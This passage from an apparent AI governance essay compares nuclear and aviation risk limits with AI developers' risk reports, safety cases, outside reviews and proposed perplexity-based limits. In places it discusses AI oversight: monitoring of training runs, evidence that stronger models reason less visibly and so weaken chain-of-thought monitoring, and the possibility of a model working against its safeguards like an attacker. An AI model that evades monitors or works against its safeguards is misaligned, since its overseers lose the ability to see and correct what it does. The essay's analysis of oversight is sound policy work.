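The goals help the NRC judge whether its regulations are strict enough, but they do not bind individual plants. In 1990 the Commission decided to use them "in a more generic sense and not to make specific licensing decisions". A plant's licence depends on whether it provides adequate protection, which complying with the regulations normally establishes. William Travers writes in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001) that the policy "was not a regulation" but influenced several regulatory actions.

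In practice, it is mainly used to decide whether existing plants must install new safety features. If a feature goes beyond adequate protection, the NRC has to show that it would make the public substantially safer, and then that the benefit justifies the cost. To show the first, staff usually estimate how much the feature would reduce the chance of severe core damage, using a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A cut from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 clearly counts as substantial. Smaller cuts need closer examination, especially if the containment would probably fail too.

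One guideline in the 1986 policy proved unusable. The policy suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define a large release. The NRC's staff spent years trying to define it and found that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the two health objectives. In 1993 the Commission allowed them to stop working on it.

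### Limits in aviation and British nuclear power

Other regulators use numbers more directly. Koessler and colleagues give the US limit for aircraft and the UK limits for nuclear plants, which are shown here with the US nuclear benchmark.

| Regulator | What the number measures | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Designs should not exceed it |
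| UK nuclear | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | Risk above it is "unacceptable" |
| UK nuclear | Death of a member of the public | 1 in a million per plant-year | Risk below it is "broadly acceptable" |
| US nuclear | Severe damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Guides rules and upgrades |

The American benchmark for core damage and the British limit on deaths are both 1 in 10,000, but they measure different risks. A reactor core can melt without killing anyone, so a plant could exceed the American benchmark and still stay within the British limit.

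Flight hours accumulate too slowly to confirm aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour directly. Because n trials without a failure rule out only risks above about 3/n, confirming the limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or 60 years for a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year. Manufacturers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts, which they can test much faster.

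When a plant's risk falls between the two British limits, its operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This means adopting any safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose 1,000 neighbours each face a 1 in 20,000 yearly risk of death from a plant. That is 0.05 expected deaths a year, so a new filter that halved the risk would prevent 0.5 expected deaths over 20 years. If the operator values a life at £2 million, the filter's benefit is £1 million.

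Suppose a regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds five times the benefit. Under ALARP, an operator would then have to install a £3 million filter that a simple comparison of costs and benefits would reject, but could refuse one that cost £20 million.

The middle band is useful when estimates are poor. It spans a factor of 100, so if an estimate of 1 in 100,000 is ten times too high or too low, the true risk is still within the band. The operator's duty then depends mostly on which improvements are available and what they cost. A band suits AI better than a single threshold would, since published estimates of catastrophic AI risk have ranges that span factors of 30 to 200.

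But regulators could not simply copy the British figures. Suppose AI caused a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that killed a million people at random from a world population of 8 billion. The risk to each person would be

0.01 × 1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1.3 in a million a year

which is barely above the level that Britain considers broadly acceptable. Limits on individual risk protect the neighbours of a dangerous plant, but they hardly register a disaster spread across the world. In 1980 the NRC's advisers had proposed separate limits on total deaths, with extra weight for accidents that kill many people at once. AI would need limits of that kind.

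### How far AI resembles these industries

Reactors and aircraft consist of parts with known failure rates. The Reactor Safety Study had gaps, but it could use records of pumps, valves and switches. An AI model has no such parts, so nobody can calculate its chance of helping a terrorist by combining component failure rates. The nearest equivalents are safeguards such as filters and monitoring, which developers can test thousands of times. Developers would still have to check for common causes of failure, because a trick that gets past the model's own refusals may also get past the filter.

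In nuclear power, a regulator set the numbers. Congress required "adequate protection", a term as vague as "acceptable" is in today's European AI rules, but it gave an expert agency the job of interpreting the term. AI companies interpret such words themselves, at least initially, so their position is closer to NASA's. NASA could set its own criteria, relax them when the schedule slipped and judge whether it had met them. If AI companies set a numerical limit under those conditions, it might be no firmer than NASA's limit on turbine blades.

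A reactor also stays much the same for decades, so an analysis that takes three years is still useful when it is finished. AI developers replace their models within months. Estimates have also been worst for new designs. Cross and Vesely (2018) report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have failed on early flights much more often than risk assessments predicted, because the assessments usually describe a mature rocket whose early faults engineers have already fixed. A frontier AI model is nearly always at a similarly early stage. Developers could reduce the problem by analysing what changes least between models, such as the security of their computers or the steps an attacker must take.

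The comparison is weakest for deliberate attacks. Unlike earthquakes, criminals and terrorists look for whatever safety measures have failed to block. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because there was no basis for measuring those risks, and promised to keep them very low by other means. Most of the dangers in AI companies' frameworks involve someone misusing a model to build weapons or attack computers, so they belong to the category the NRC declined to quantify. Accidental loss of control looks more like a reactor accident, unless the model works against its safeguards as a human attacker would.

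## Can a policy stay flexible and still be checked?

A company can stay free to decide and still let outsiders check a good deal if it publishes its risk estimate and lets someone independent challenge it. Anthropic and OpenAI both moved in this direction in 2026. Anthropic now publishes regular risk assessments that outside experts sometimes review, and OpenAI has drawn up guidelines for written safety arguments that should come before its most advanced training. Neither arrangement appears to require the company to publish a probability, although doing so would only slightly limit its discretion.

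### One estimate under four rules

Suppose a company's analysts put the chance that a new model causes a defined catastrophe at 1% a year, with a 90% range of 0.4% to 3%. The 1% is their median, so they think the true figure is as likely to be above it as below. Four rules would treat this estimate differently.

| Rule | Decision | What an outsider can check | Discretion that remains | How to game it |
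|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median must not exceed 1% | Release, with nothing to spare | Whether the stated median is over the limit | How analysts arrive at the median | Shave the estimate slightly |
| The top of the range must not exceed 1% | No release until the top falls by two thirds | Whether the stated top is over the limit | How wide to make the range | Report a narrower range |
| No limit, but the company must publish the estimate and explain its decision | Release, with a public defence of a 1% risk | Whether the explanation holds up, and whether the next estimate is higher | The whole decision | Write an explanation that would fit any figure |
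| If the top of the range exceeds 1%, outsiders must review the case | Review, after which the company decides | Whether the review happened and what it concluded | The final decision | Pick a friendly reviewer or withhold evidence |

A limit on the median is easy to understand but also easy to cheat. The company would have to hold the model back at 1.1%, but the range spans a factor of 7.5, so nobody could show that an estimate of 1% was less honest than one of 1.1%. The rule also ignores uncertainty, so the model would still pass if the range around the same median were 0.1% to 10%. But if the uncertainty is lognormal, that wider range would raise the mean of the analysts' estimate from about 1.2% to about 2.7%, and expected deaths depend on the mean.

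A limit on the top of the range makes the company show that the risk is low. Better evidence would be enough only if it also lowered the median, because the top of the range cannot be below the median. The company would probably need safeguards that cut the whole estimate to a third of its current level. It could also cheat by reporting a 50% range instead of a 90% one, which would lower the top from 3% to about 1.6% without changing anyone's view of the risk. The rule therefore has to specify the range's confidence level.

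Under a duty to explain, the company still releases the model, but someone has to sign a statement that the company accepts a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and considers 3% plausible. Some boards would find that hard to approve. If the company estimates 2% for its next model and gives the same explanation, readers will notice.

The review rule reduces the temptation to report a low figure. In the earlier example, a company facing a $9 billion pause would wait until it was 90% sure that its model had crossed the threshold before reporting it. If crossing led only to a $100 million review, it would report at 1%. The rule is weak if the reviewer's findings stay private, because the company can then ignore them without consequence.

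If new safeguards halved the risk to 0.5%, with a range of 0.2% to 1.5%, they would easily satisfy the first rule. The second rule would still block the release, and the fourth would still require a review. The fourth rule seems the best of the four for estimates this rough, because a false alarm takes weeks of a reviewer's time instead of causing a halt of unknown length.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

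Anthropic's current system combines parts of the third and fourth rules. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what each Risk Report must contain:

- how the company chose which threats to assess, and what those threats are;
- evidence about what each model can do and how it behaves;
- the safeguards in place and how well they work;
- for each threat, the absolute risk that remains after safeguards;
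- an overall assessment, and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks.

In each report, Anthropic must also record notable changes to the safeguards it described in the previous one, goals it missed, and decisions to use powerful new models internally between reports. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, it must compare its models with theirs and say what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

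This gives outsiders plenty to check, but none of these items has to include a probability. The headings of the August report and METR's review of it described risk in words such as "low". A company with the hypothetical 1% estimate could write a report in the same style, and readers would not learn whether "low" meant 1% or 0.01%, or whether the risk had tripled since a previous report that used the same word.

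Outside review is compulsory only if a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree. The chief executive, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the official responsible for the policy can decide that a report leaves out that much. The Trust can also request a review in other cases.

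The rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend on it entirely for revenue and reputation, and the individual reviewers cannot have close personal ties to anyone at Anthropic. The Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers see almost everything, and they publish their disagreements and whether they think the redactions were reasonable.

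Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met the threshold exposed a gap in the first condition. The review clause applies when "a model" crosses the threshold, but Anthropic based the announcement on its overall progress and expectations, not on any one released model. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the text whether Anthropic must send its next heavily redacted report to a reviewer. It may do so anyway, since METR reviewed part of the August report even though Anthropic had concluded that its models were below the threshold.

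Reviewers also have no veto. The chief executive and the responsible official decide whether a Risk Report's assessment is adequate. Because the report covers models that Anthropic has already deployed, a critical review can influence the next release more easily than the last one. A separate yearly audit provides process accountability by checking whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but under the policy it will not focus on "substantive outcomes".

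The simplest improvement would be to add a range of probabilities to the analysis of each threat. Anthropic already promises to say when it considers a risk significant in absolute terms, so it must have some view of how large the risk is. Staff may object that a figure for loss of control would be little more than a guess, but they could publish it with that label.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

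*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A safety case can combine tests, engineering arguments and numerical estimates, so a company need not reduce all its evidence to one figure.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says the company should have structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate. OpenAI does not expect to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power soon.

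*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. The safety case covers how the company trains the model to behave well, confines it to a secure environment and monitors it. Another member of the team then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and independently assessing the risk. After the training team responds, the case goes to a panel that includes a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run.

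Individual vetoes are stricter than a majority vote. Suppose there are three reviewers, and each has a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous run. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

compared with 65% for a majority. Vetoes also produce more false alarms. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of objecting to a safe run, the panel stops 27% of safe runs with vetoes and 3% with a majority. In reality the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so their errors will often coincide, and the true advantage of the veto is probably smaller.

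Some of OpenAI's rules are exact without involving a probability of catastrophe. For example, if nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. An auditor with access to the logs could easily check whether this rule was followed. Staff could still game it by acknowledging alerts without investigating them, or by classifying fewer alerts as high priority. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do during training, which would make both tricks easier to detect.

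The public sees much less than an auditor would. Internal oversight bodies and auditors can read the safety cases, while OpenAI promises to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents. Outsiders would therefore learn most about the arguments that failed. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it released them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, also describes protections for later stages, with alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and safeguards against large-scale misuse once the public can use it.

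A safety case also needs a standard for what counts as safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk", so whoever approves the case must still decide how much risk is acceptable. Without a stated limit, two executives could approve the same argument even if one tolerates a 1% risk and the other only 0.01%. Members of the CIA's Board of National Estimates similarly approved the phrase "serious possibility" while having different probabilities in mind.

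### A shared limit based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits that several developers would adopt together. A common limit would reduce the cost of slowing down alone.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. If a model gives the correct next word an average probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally probable words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

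Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of the current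 text, though a company could fill in those gaps later.

Even with a figure filled in, this would measure capability rather than risk. Suppose the company with the 1% estimate adds a filter that stops half of all attackers. The risk might fall to about 0.5%, but the model's perplexity would stay the same. Two developers' models could also have identical perplexity scores even if one developer guards its model carefully and the other lets anyone download it.

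OpenAI deals with this by pairing the number with a judgement. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis, notes that a score could show when a model needs extra scrutiny, but reviewers would still need a way to decide whether people can monitor it well enough. Used this way, perplexity would determine when a model is examined, as the 1% does in the review rule, and the standard for passing would remain in words.

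Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of capability because it covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites OpenAI figures that show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. A developer that wanted to evade such a limit could stop improving its pretraining and spend the money on reinforcement learning.

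Comparing companies is difficult too, because models divide text into units called tokens in different ways. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has a loss of 3 bits on each, while another splits it into 75 tokens and has a loss of 4 bits on each. Both have a total loss of 300 bits, so they predict the passage equally well. But their perplexities are

2³ = 8 and 2⁴ = 16

Dividing the total loss by the length of the passage would fix this. Developers would still need to agree on the test passages and keep them out of the training data.

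The best argument for using perplexity is that it may be related to the danger OpenAI wants to check first. One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes down while it works. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes this monitoring less useful. A developer whose model's perplexity falls sharply would then have a specific reason to test whether its monitoring still works. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called perplexity a natural metric to base limits on.

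*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December, in answer to OpenAI. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system for pacing development would have to make up for them. Within two weeks, two rival companies had published figures they would normally keep secret. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Companies will evidently disclose sensitive numbers when no penalty depends on them, which fits the idea that they object less to publishing numbers than to being bound by them.

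### Forecasts that can be scored within months

A company could also publish probabilities for smaller events that could precede a catastrophe. Suppose it forecasts a 10% chance each month that outside testers find a general way past its safeguards, which means about one such month a year. If testers succeed in five months out of 12, the forecast is almost certainly wrong, because a true rate of 10% would produce five or more such months only about 0.4% of the time.

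That result would also affect the estimate of catastrophic risk. If the risk is proportional to how often safeguards fail, and they fail about four times as often as expected, the median estimate rises from 1% to about 4%. The company would keep full discretion over its releases, but everyone could see that its stated risk needed to change.

Companies could also forecast perplexity. Kaplan says researchers can use loss to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, said nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's perplexity chart. A company could settle whether capabilities are predictable by publishing, before each training run, the probability that its next model will pass certain tests of dangerous capabilities. The European Code already asks signatories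 to forecast when they will pass their next capability tier, so the AI Office could score some predictions without any new law.

A bad record on common events is more informative than a good one. A company that misjudges events it sees every month has not earned much trust in its estimates of events it has never seen. A good record still cannot validate the final estimate, because nobody can check how likely a successful attack is to cause mass deaths.

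Companies could also choose easy questions or influence the results. A developer that bans people who probe its safeguards will record fewer failures. Outsiders should therefore choose the questions and make a fixed number of attempts to get past the safeguards each month.

### Estimates made by outsiders

An independent team has less reason to report a low figure, but it depends on the company for evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

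Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, so another team might have reached a different conclusion. Still, METR had negotiated the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than a company's unsupported word, and it tells readers more than many confidential audits do.

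A probability would be especially useful in such cases, because it can summarise secret evidence without revealing it. METR could publish an estimate of 1%, with a range of 0.4% to 3%, while Anthropic kept its training methods private. A single team's estimate would be hard to judge, but Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from more than one organisation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says these evaluators will have access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, and will verify safety practices and report incidents. If three teams estimated the risk separately and got 0.5%, 1% and 4%, readers would see how far experts with the same evidence disagree.

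Voluntary access remains a weakness because a company can decline to invite a severe reviewer back, and reviewers know this. Long contracts, or a body like the Trust that controls appointments, would help, but a legal right of access would be more secure.

### Limits set by a regulator

A regulator could both provide that right and set the limit. Anthropic, whose policy favours third-party oversight, wants countries to use similar standards of evidence so that developers do not choose the most lenient one. Until such regulation exists, Anthropic suggests that auditors and standards bodies could provide some of the oversight voluntarily.

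The main difficulty is that a regulator might set a strict limit on risk and then have to accept the company's own estimate of that risk, which the company would have a reason to understate. The regulator would also be choosing a figure for a technology that changes every few months.

Separating the tasks would help with the first problem. The regulator would choose the limit and say which part of the range it applies to, independent evaluators would estimate the risk, and the company would choose its safeguards. With a 1% limit on the top of the range, the company in the example would know it had to cut the risk to about a third, but could do so with better filters, fewer users or a less capable model. The regulator could put the figure in guidance that it reviews every year instead of in a statute, and at first use it to trigger reviews.

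The company would also have to decide in advance what to do when evaluators disagree. If one team put the risk at up to 0.9% and another at up to 4%, the company would naturally prefer the first estimate. A cautious rule would use the higher estimate until the teams had explained the difference. This would also give the company a reason to share evidence that could resolve the disagreement.
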